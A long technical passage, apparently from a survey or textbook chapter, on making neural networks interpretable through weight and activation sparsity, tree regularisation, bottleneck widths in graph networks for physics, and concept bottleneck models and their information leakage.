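A developer can also decide in advance how many weights to keep. After each training step, the computer keeps that number of the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. The next step can still change the weights that were set to zero. If the smallest nonzero weight is 0.02 and the next step moves a zero weight to 0.03, the computer keeps the 0.03 weight and sets the 0.02 weight to zero. This method needs no λ because the developer sets the limit directly, just as an analyst can limit a tree to ten leaves.

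In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) compared this method with random gates on a small language task. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. With a strong penalty, training often shut every gate and the network stopped learning, so the researchers had to stop the penalty from rewarding reductions below a set size.

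### Tree regularisation

The number of connections in a network is only a rough guide to how complex its behaviour is. A network with few connections may still follow a rule that nobody can work out by hand. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore penalised complex behaviour instead of the weights. Their method, tree regularisation, favours networks whose predictions a small decision tree can imitate.

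The method runs the network on a set of examples and records its yes-or-no predictions. It then fits a decision tree to those predictions, not to the true outcomes, and prunes the tree. The penalty is the pruned tree's average path length. The chain tree in the loan example had an average path length of 1.5, so a network that behaved like that tree would add 1.5λ to the objective.

Fitting a tree gives no gradient, because a slight change in the network's weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore used a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from all of the main network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient and can be added to the loss.

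The second network learned from earlier versions of the main network whose path lengths the researchers had already measured. Few of these existed at first, so the researchers added networks with random weights. Later, they dropped the oldest examples, which no longer resembled the current network.

Wu and colleagues first tried the penalty on points separated by a parabola. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the network's boundary into a straight line, which predicted poorly. The tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, which roughly followed the curve and took few tests to describe.

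They then trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of it. The tasks used hospital records, HIV treatment histories and speech recordings. The table shows how much higher networks trained with the tree penalty scored than those trained with L1 or L2, when trees of similar path length could imitate them. The score is the same ranking measure that Parikh reports for the FICO data.

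| Task | Average path length | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of sepsis patients | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Speech sounds that stop the flow of air | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Low immune-cell count in HIV patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV patients who miss their medication | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |

The comparison somewhat favours the tree penalty, because the researchers measured complexity by path length, which only that penalty minimises. Decision trees fitted directly to the outcomes were less accurate than the networks, but this was before algorithms such as GOSDT made exact search more practical. A better small tree might have narrowed the gap.

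A sepsis specialist found the trees useful. The tree for mechanical ventilation used measures of breathing, which made sense. The tree for deaths in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with organ failure. This odd result led to ideas about what information the data lacked.

The tree still only approximates the network. It agreed with the network on 81 to 93% of test cases, depending on the task, so it was wrong about the network's prediction for up to about one patient in five. On the speech data, the extra computation added only about 4% to the training time, because the researchers updated the second network just once every 25 passes through the data. But that network takes every weight of the main network as an input, which worked for networks with up to hundreds of units but would be impractical for a language model with billions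 of weights. A tree is also of little use when the inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually.

### Language models with one nonzero weight in a thousand

For language models, Gao and colleagues returned to counting connections. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of text. Most are transformers, in which every token has a long list of numbers called residual channels. Each layer reads from these channels and adds to them. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of ordinary neurons process each token separately.

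Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by larger language models. They released the work in November 2025, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Training begins with every weight in use. Over the first half of training, the number of weights left nonzero after each step falls steadily, until only about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few residual channels, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

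The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. They left every neuron with at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the risk that it would stop responding to anything. They gave the model a full table of how often each token follows every other token, so that the few remaining weights would not have to store those frequencies.

To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, and another is to tell whether a loop is a "for" loop or a "while" loop. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 while every other part of the network stayed at its average activation. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

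The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models with no limit on nonzero weights) that had the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. By these tests, the circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the task, though Drori (2026) has questioned whether such circuits show how the full model works.

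### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string can begin with a single or double quotation mark, but it must end with the same kind. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how the most interpretable models handle this in four steps. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello` and the model has to predict the closing mark.

First, the token for the opening quotation mark switches on one residual channel if the mark is single and another if it is double. Two neurons in the first layer then combine these channels. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other distinguishes single from double. In simplified numbers, they compute the following.

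| Token | Detector | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Double quotation mark | 1 | 1 |
| Single quotation mark | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

In the third step, an attention head at the last token scores each earlier token by multiplying the detector's value there by a constant. If the constant is 8, the opening mark scores 8 and every other token scores 0. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the mark gets about 3,000 times as much weight as any other token. The head therefore copies the mark's type, 1, almost unchanged to the last token. In the final step, a positive value raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative value raises the probability of a single mark.

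The whole circuit has nine edges and 12 nodes, which include neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so their role in this task doesn't fully describe them.

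Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as a list gets longer, which suggests that long nested lists could make the model fail. After ten tokens, the average is 0.2 for a nested list with two opening brackets and 0.1 for a flat list with one. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should close it with only one bracket.

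Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists cause this mistake in the full model. Long lists also caused it in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the sparse circuit had revealed something about how those models count. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model, which closed a flat list with two brackets.

The researchers chose three circuits to study in detail because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain the computation in the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

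### The cost of sparse weights

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss on ordinary code. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and a lower loss. The larger model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more possible connections where they can be placed. For example, a million nonzero weights average 100 per neuron across 10,000 neurons, but only 25 across 40,000. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

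The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on full blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other calculations. Better software and fewer inactive neurons would make sparse models more efficient. But even a chip designed for sparse models could not match one designed for dense models, because the wiring needed to send any weight to any position takes up space. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train leading models in this way.

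One alternative is to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model, with a bridge before every attention and neuron layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training also rewarded matching the dense model's predictions when one model started the computation and the other finished it.

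The researchers tested the bridges by editing the sparse model. They gave it code with a double quotation mark, set the channel for the type of mark to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon instead of a line break, worked less well. Both tests used four-layer models. The researchers suggest that training a sparse model only on a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception, might be practical even when the dense model is large.

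### Describing single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. They then tested the best rule on new text.

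A good rule has to cover the places where the weight matters and no others. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of that increase, or 0.0003, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are true almost everywhere. For one weight in the Python model, a rule that covers only the words "import" and "from" passed.

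| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed a stricter test on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are of sampled nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same design and training text. On the stricter test, the sparse one had about six times as many describable weights. The percentages differed by up to about 30 points depending on which of four language models Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used to write the rules, but the order of the studied models stayed the same.

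Most rules list tokens, so a weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would fail the test. A rule also describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. Even so, studying single weights can show detail that studying whole neurons misses. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers, while others matter for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

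### Limiting activations instead of weights

Many neurons in ordinary language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Limiting activations addresses this. If a model has many neurons but only a few can be active for each token, each neuron can specialise.

A weak limit on complexity may not be enough to make a network interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier activation function, SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppress the others. With SoLU, more neurons each represented a single concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later step that rescales activations could amplify those mixtures again.

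Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set a strict limit in a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. In each neuron layer, they kept the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. They trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven layer widths and five settings for K, including no limit. They then fitted the loss with the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

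where M is the number of neurons in a layer divided by 256, the number of residual channels. The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss. If K falls from 64 to 8, the predicted loss rises by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Such a small exponent makes sparsity look cheap, but the formula comes from one small design and one simple data set. Very wide layers also waste neurons. At the largest width, with K at 8, 23% of neurons almost never became active.

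For further tests, the researchers chose a model with 8,192 neurons in each layer and a K of 8. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe it from the text that activated it most. The language model then used only this description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
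| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone therefore explains little of the improvement. The sparse model's circuits were also small. To predict "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reach 95% of the full model's probability. At most 50 neurons were enough for 14 of 15 other prompts. However, each of these circuits explains a single prediction, while those of Gao and colleagues have to work for every example of a task. The connections between neurons also remain dense, so it is easier to learn what a neuron responds to than how the model computes that response.

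Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process to see how polysemantic neurons might arise. They distilled a sparse layer into a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, by training the dense layer to imitate the sparse one. The dense layer left about 8% of the variation in the sparse layer's output unexplained. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of that associated with each dense neuron. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", certain words after "together" and expressions of time after "upon". In this model at least, compressing specialised neurons into a smaller layer was enough to produce neurons with unrelated meanings.

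### Using a limit only during training

A complexity limit may be useful even if it applies only during training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) added gates to a small transformer. For each input, the gates let through only the k most relevant neurons and attention units. At each training step, they calculated the loss with and without the gates and trained the model to lower the sum. They removed the gates after training, which left an ordinary transformer.

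One circuit works out who receives something, such as Mary in "Mary and John went to a shop and John gave a drink to Mary". It had 79 edges in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the models trained with gates. Stronger limits didn't consistently give smaller circuits. With one version of the gates, the circuit had 30 edges when k was 4 but 54 under the stronger limit of k = 2.

Ferrao and colleagues also report, to their surprise, that overall sparsity fell. They measured sparsity by a normalised L1 sum of the weights, which rose from 0.44 in the ordinary model to between 0.62 and 0.76. But L1 depends on the size of the weights as well as on how many are zero, so doubling every weight doubles the sum without adding any connections. The result therefore shows that the weights grew larger, which is compatible with smaller circuits, but doesn't establish that fewer weights were zero.

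The models with gates also predicted text less well, with perplexity 13 to 22% higher than the ordinary model's. Some of the difference in circuit size might therefore arise because the models with gates were weaker. Gao and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with the same loss.

### When to use each penalty

For a small network on tabular data, L1 is the easiest penalty to try, especially for reducing the number of inputs. Random gates are better when shrinkage hurts accuracy or when the developer wants to remove whole neurons. If the network has to be extremely sparse, keeping a fixed number of the largest weights is more reliable, and the developer doesn't have to search for a suitable λ.

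Tree regularisation suits a doctor or loan officer who needs to follow most predictions by hand and can accept that the tree's prediction sometimes differs from the network's. Before using it, the developer should check whether a small tree fitted directly to the outcomes is as accurate as the network. That tree would itself be the model, so its explanation would be correct for every case.

For a language model, the choice between sparse weights and sparse activations depends on what the researcher wants to understand. Sparse weights are worth the large amount of compute they need when the aim is to trace a computation connection by connection in a small model. If it is enough to know what each neuron responds to, the researcher can strictly limit activations instead, which requires a wider layer but leaves the weights dense. Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity improved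 their weight-sparse models, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

A developer who already has a trained model may prefer to make its attention sparse. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, while keeping performance close to the original. This makes it easier to see where information comes from, but the neurons that process it can remain as polysemantic as before.

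## Setting the width of an intermediate layer

Korznikov and colleagues produced neurons that each had several unrelated meanings by compressing a sparse layer into one with an eighth as many neurons. A layer can also be too wide to interpret. If it has more units than there are quantities to pass on, training can spread a single quantity over many of them.

Suppose the next layer needs one number, f. A single unit can pass on f itself, perhaps rescaled. Two units can hold f/2 + g and f/2 − g for any g, and the next layer recovers f by adding them. The output is correct whatever g is, but if g is large, a person who looks at either unit sees mostly g.

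Suppose the next layer needs the answers to two yes-or-no questions, A and B, but has only one unit to read. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the unit can take the value A + 2B, which is different for each of the four combinations of answers. A flexible next layer can work out both answers from this value, so the network stays accurate, but the unit has two meanings. If the next layer only computes a weighted sum, it can't separate A from B, so accuracy falls.

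### Particles that exchange messages

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of width on simulated particles moving under known forces. Each simulation had four or eight particles in two or three dimensions, with forces such as spring forces, electric forces and attractions that weaken with distance. They trained graph networks, which represent objects and the links between them, to predict each particle's acceleration.

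Each network has two parts. The first takes the properties of two particles, such as their masses, charges and positions, and computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages sent to each particle, component by component. The second part uses this sum and the particle's own properties to predict its acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same structure, because the forces on a body add up and its acceleration is the total force divided by its mass. A message could therefore represent a force, although the training data include accelerations but no forces.

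The researchers trained four versions of the network, including the following three. The standard version had 100 components in each message and no penalty on them. The bottleneck version had as many components as the force, which is two for particles in a plane and three for particles in space. The L1 version had 100 components and a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of their absolute values. This penalty applies to the messages, whereas the L1 penalties described earlier apply to weights.

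The KL version also had 100 components, but each was random, with a mean and a spread computed by the network. Its penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured how far each component's probability distribution was from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A component that carries no information can match that normal distribution exactly and so have no penalty.

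### Why messages of the right width must be forces

Cranmer and colleagues sketch an argument that a message with as many components as the force has to be a linear transformation of it. Leaving mass aside, let f₁, f₂ and so on be the true forces on a particle, e₁, e₂ and so on the messages, and φ the second part of the network. If the predictions are perfect for any number of neighbours, then

φ(e₁ + e₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + …

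With a single neighbour, this becomes φ(e₁) = f₁, and the same is true of each of the other messages. Substituting these into the first equation gives

φ(e₁ + e₂ + …) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂) + …

A continuous function with this property for all messages is linear, so φ multiplies the summed message by a matrix A. If the message and the force have the same number of components and A is invertible, then

e = A⁻¹f.

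Each component of the message is then a weighted sum of the components of the force.

If the message has 100 components and the force is two-dimensional, A has two rows and 100 columns, so it has no inverse. At least 98 independent directions in the message have no effect on the output, so the network can put anything there, like g in the earlier example. The prediction is still correct, but the individual components needn't resemble the force.

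The argument also assumes that the network works for any number of neighbours. If every particle in the training data has exactly three neighbours, a message of f + 5 works as well as f, because φ can subtract 15 from the sum. With four neighbours, the prediction is off by 5. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), reports that networks with wide messages can "cheat" when they train on a fixed number of bodies. Testing on a different number of bodies can expose this.

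### How closely the messages matched the forces

For each trained network, Cranmer and colleagues picked the two or three message components that carried the most information, judged by how much they varied or by their KL divergence. They then fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives R², the share of the variation the fit explains.

| Force | Dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
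|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 2 | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges | 3 | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r attraction | 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r attraction | 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r² attraction | 2 | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r² attraction | 3 | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs | 2 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs | 3 | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

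Prediction error barely reflects these differences. For springs in two dimensions, the error was 0.047 for the standard network, 0.046 for the bottleneck and 0.045 for L1. The three networks are almost equally accurate, but only the bottleneck and L1 networks have messages that a physicist would recognise. The KL network's error was 1.7, so its penalty greatly reduced accuracy and still gave a poorer match than the bottleneck or L1.

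The results for charged particles are a reason not to rely on L1. In three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four, 0.94 against 0.99 for the bottleneck, but its messages were almost unrelated to the forces. A penalty of fixed weight has less influence when prediction errors are large, but this can't fully explain the failure, because L1 worked for the 1/r² attraction in three dimensions, where the error was higher, at 3.4.

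When *SymTorch* (2026) repeated the experiment, L1 and KL again failed to recover the law for charges. A new version that prunes message components found the right number of them by itself and recovered the law, though its test error was higher than L1's (19.40 compared with 18.06).

A bottleneck of the right width was the most reliable choice for readability, but models trained with L1 usually predicted slightly better after the same amount of training. Cranmer and colleagues suggest this may be related to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network is easier to train because it is more likely to contain a small part with lucky starting weights.

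### Force laws from the messages

The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the most informative message component and chose the formula with the largest drop in log error per unit of added complexity. In the formulas below, Δx, Δy and Δz are the distances between two particles along each axis, r is the total distance, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force.

| Simulation | Network | Formula for one component |
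|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | L1 | 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025 |
| 1/r² attraction, 3D | Bottleneck | (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)m₂/r³ |
| Force only beyond a distance of 2, 2D | L1 | 0.19rΔx + 0.15rΔy if r > 2, otherwise 0; then subtract 0.038 |

The spring formula is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is zero at r = 1, the length at which the simulated springs exert no force. It mixes Δx and Δy because the argument guarantees only a weighted sum of the force components. L1 can't remove the mixture here because the simulated forces are equally likely to point in any direction. They form a round cloud, on which varimax also fails, and every rotation has the same average penalty.

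In the second formula, Δx/r and Δy/r give the direction of the force, which leaves 1/r² for its strength. The simulated force is also proportional to m₁, the mass of the particle it acts on, but the formula omits m₁ because the network predicts acceleration, which is force divided by m₁. *SymTorch* reports the same omission as a limitation of the method. A reader who wants the force itself has to multiply the formula by m₁.

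Over the eight cases in the R² table, the search recovered the correct law from every bottleneck network, from all the L1 networks except the two for charges, and from four KL networks. It never succeeded with the standard networks. The KL count may be too high, because it includes springs in three dimensions, and another search program reduced that message to 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which has no rest length.

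Physics can also suggest a different quantity to pass on. Cranmer and colleagues trained a second kind of network to compute the system's total energy as a sum of terms for single particles and for pairs. Since energy is a single number, each message needs only one component in any number of dimensions. For charges, the message gave 0.0019q₁q₂/r, the correct form for the energy of two charges, plus terms that don't depend on position. The energy network predicted springs more accurately than the L1 network but charges in three dimensions less accurately, with an error of 3.5.

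### A formula for dark matter

The researchers also tried the method on a problem where nobody knew the formula or the right width. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. They used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos to train a network. From the properties of a halo and its neighbours, the network predicted how much denser than average the matter around that halo was.

They gave the messages 100 components and an L1 penalty. After training, one component had a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the other 99 had standard deviations below 0.00000001. The prediction therefore needed only one number from each neighbour. Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave

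eᵢ = sum over neighbours j of (0.438 + Mⱼ) / (7.06 + (15.5 dᵢⱼ)^20.3)

predicted excess density = −0.156 + eᵢ / (3.80 + 0.0809 Mᵢ),

where M is a halo's mass and dᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j. The researchers took the form of the equations from the network and then refitted the constants to the data.

The exponent of 20.3 makes the formula easier to understand than it looks, because a neighbour's influence drops sharply around the distance at which the two terms in the first denominator are equal. A neighbour at 80% of that distance has about 99% of its full influence, but one at 120% has only about 2%. The first equation therefore comes close to adding up the mass within a fixed radius, as a formula designed by hand already did. The two formulas differ more in how they use the central halo's own mass. The handmade formula multiplies the sum by a linear function of this mass,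 while the new one divides by such a function.

The new formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the handmade one and 0.421 for predicting the same value everywhere. Without the halo masses, the method found a similar formula that used relative speeds instead, but its error of 0.120 was barely lower than the handmade formula's.

To see what happens outside the training range, the researchers removed the 20% of halos with an excess density above 1 and repeated the whole process. They obtained the same form of equation. The table compares its errors with the network's.

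| Model | Error on the training data | Error on the removed halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula from the network | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network in the range the network had learned. Outside that range, the formula's error barely rose while the network's more than doubled, and the formula gained more accuracy there than it lost within the range. This is one data set, and a formula with the wrong form could extrapolate badly.

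### Layers made of named concepts

A developer can decide what each unit will mean before training, rather than working it out afterwards as the physicists did. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an image network so that it had one unit per concept, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". The network predicts the concepts from the image, then uses only those predictions to produce its answer. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

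A concept layer also lets people correct the network. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray, they can change the value of the bone-spur unit and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they substantially improved accuracy.

The two parts of the network can learn separately, with the second part training on the true concept labels, or together, by minimising the error in the answer plus a weighted error in the concepts. For grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten concepts, joint training gave a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. For identifying 200 species of birds with 112 concepts, the network misidentified 24.0% of photographs after separate training and 19.9% after joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

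Part of the advantage of joint training may come from what researchers call leakage, where a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. A unit for "black wing" produces a number between 0 and 1, and any high value means the bird has black wings. If it produces 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, the second part of the network can use the difference to distinguish them, even though both have black wings.

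*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) measured how much information about a missing concept can leak into the units for other concepts. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was yes if at least two were true. The network had units for only two of the concepts. When one of these is true and the other false, the answer depends entirely on the third, so a model given only the correct labels for the two has to guess in half of all cases. Such a model has a ranking score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The jointly trained network scored 0.999 because the exact values of its two units also encoded the third concept.

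Adding a spare unit didn't solve the problem. The researchers hoped the unit would learn the missing concept, but it did so in only some runs, and it sometimes also carried information about the named concepts.

Leakage can occur even if the concept layer never trains on the final label. Mahinpei and colleagues trained two units to detect handwritten fours and fives, using only images of other digits, so the correct concept label was always no. A second network then used the two units' outputs to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Predicting from the correct concept labels would give 50% accuracy, but predicting from the units' outputs gave 69%. A unit's confidence that an image is not a four varies with the shape of the digit, and the second network could use that variation.

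### Random concepts

If units can carry so much besides their names, the names may contribute little to accuracy. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that a layer of meaningless units can pass on everything the network needs. Suppose an image network summarises each picture in d numbers, and each of k "concepts" is a weighted sum of them with random weights. The average squared error in reproducing any linear classifier of those d numbers is then at most

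C × (1 − k/d) for k below d, and 0 for k of at least d,

where C depends on the classifier and the data. With half as many random units as numbers, the bound is half of C. With as many units as numbers, the units form d equations in d unknowns, so the next layer can undo the mixing and lose nothing.

A concept layer as wide as the layer before it is therefore no real restriction, and high accuracy doesn't show that the layer's concepts mean anything. On CIFAR-10, random units came close to the best accuracy when each class could use enough of them.

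Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting the number of concepts each class uses instead of the total number. They call the average number of nonzero weights per class the number of effective concepts. The layer can then hold hundreds of concepts, but a reader needs to check only about five to understand one class. Their method uses an object detector to check that each concept is visible in the training images. The table shows accuracy with five effective concepts. "Label-free" is an earlier method that gets its concepts from a language model, and the backbone is the image network that supplies the d numbers.

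| Data and backbone | Random units | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In the first three rows, random units do clearly worse than meaningful ones under the limit. In the last row, random units beat the label-free concepts by 15 points and came within seven points of the best method. A limit of five therefore does not reliably prevent leakage, and developers should run the random baseline on their own network.

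The limit does make explanations more faithful to the model. Many systems explain a prediction by listing its five most important concepts, even if the model uses hundreds. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did between 81% and 98% of predictions from two other methods. Only 0.12% changed for the model trained under the limit.

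### Removing leakage or controlling it

Concept training requires each unit to predict its concept, but doesn't stop the unit from holding other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty to prevent this. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is based on the squared distance between the unit's average value and a target of 3 for yes or −3 for no. The method also adds random noise to the unit, which blurs small differences. A unit for "black wing" can then carry little information that distinguishes two species with black wings.

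Some relevant facts are not on the concept list. The researchers measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about these facts that the layer removes, beyond what the concepts themselves reveal. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and for MPI3D, a set of artificial scenes in which the network has to name an object's shape.

| Penalty | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
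|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty removed all measured leakage, but accuracy fell to 24.9% because the listed concepts contain little information about shape. Without a penalty, the model had scored perfectly by using information outside the list. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when images are varied.

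*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth keeping. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage is often too inaccurate to use. On a bird task with 22 concepts, a strict concept model reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well as the strict model did.

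The wider model's training objective included an extra term, the model's loss when all 22 named units held their true values. This encourages the network to use the named units where it can and the others only for the rest. To check this, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the wider and strict models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models with different random starts. Without the extra term, only 2.01 were the same.

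Such a model can still give a worse answer after a partial correction. Suppose a network grades arthritis by adding one point for a bone spur and one for a narrow joint. A patient has a spur but no narrowing, and the network misses the spur and wrongly detects narrowing. The two mistakes cancel, so the grade of 1 is correct. If a doctor corrects only the spur, the grade rises to 2, and it returns to 1 only when the doctor also corrects the narrowing.

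In practice, people will rarely check every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that corrections can make predictions arbitrarily worse on average, even in models that almost satisfy Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. They also found that training with all concepts corrected doesn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few. They added a penalty that applies when one more correction raises the loss. Using this penalty along with the loss for fully corrected concepts substantially reduced the harm without reducing accuracy.

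*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple test for leakage, in which the developer shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The concepts then carry no information about the answer, so accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Any accuracy above that must come from leakage. The paper's own model passed this test, while the label-free model leaked strongly.

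A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored leakage by how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts contain than the true concepts do. An energy-based model scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. But the energy-based model predicts the answer directly from the image, so its concepts carry little extra information about the answer and don't explain its predictions.

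### Limiting bits instead of units

Leakage is possible because a single unit can hold a number with many decimal places, so limiting the number of units doesn't restrict how much information passes through. A developer can limit the information itself, measured in bits, by adding noise to each unit and penalising the network for making its values stand out from the noise. The KL penalty on the particle messages works this way. A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 1.2 bits.

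A limit on a shared layer controls the total amount of information but doesn't show which inputs it came from. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, therefore give each input its own noisy channel, before the network combines any of them. The objective is

prediction loss + β × total bits from all inputs.

Training starts with β close to zero and gradually raises it until no information gets through. A single run produces a series of models, from the most detailed to one that doesn't use its inputs.

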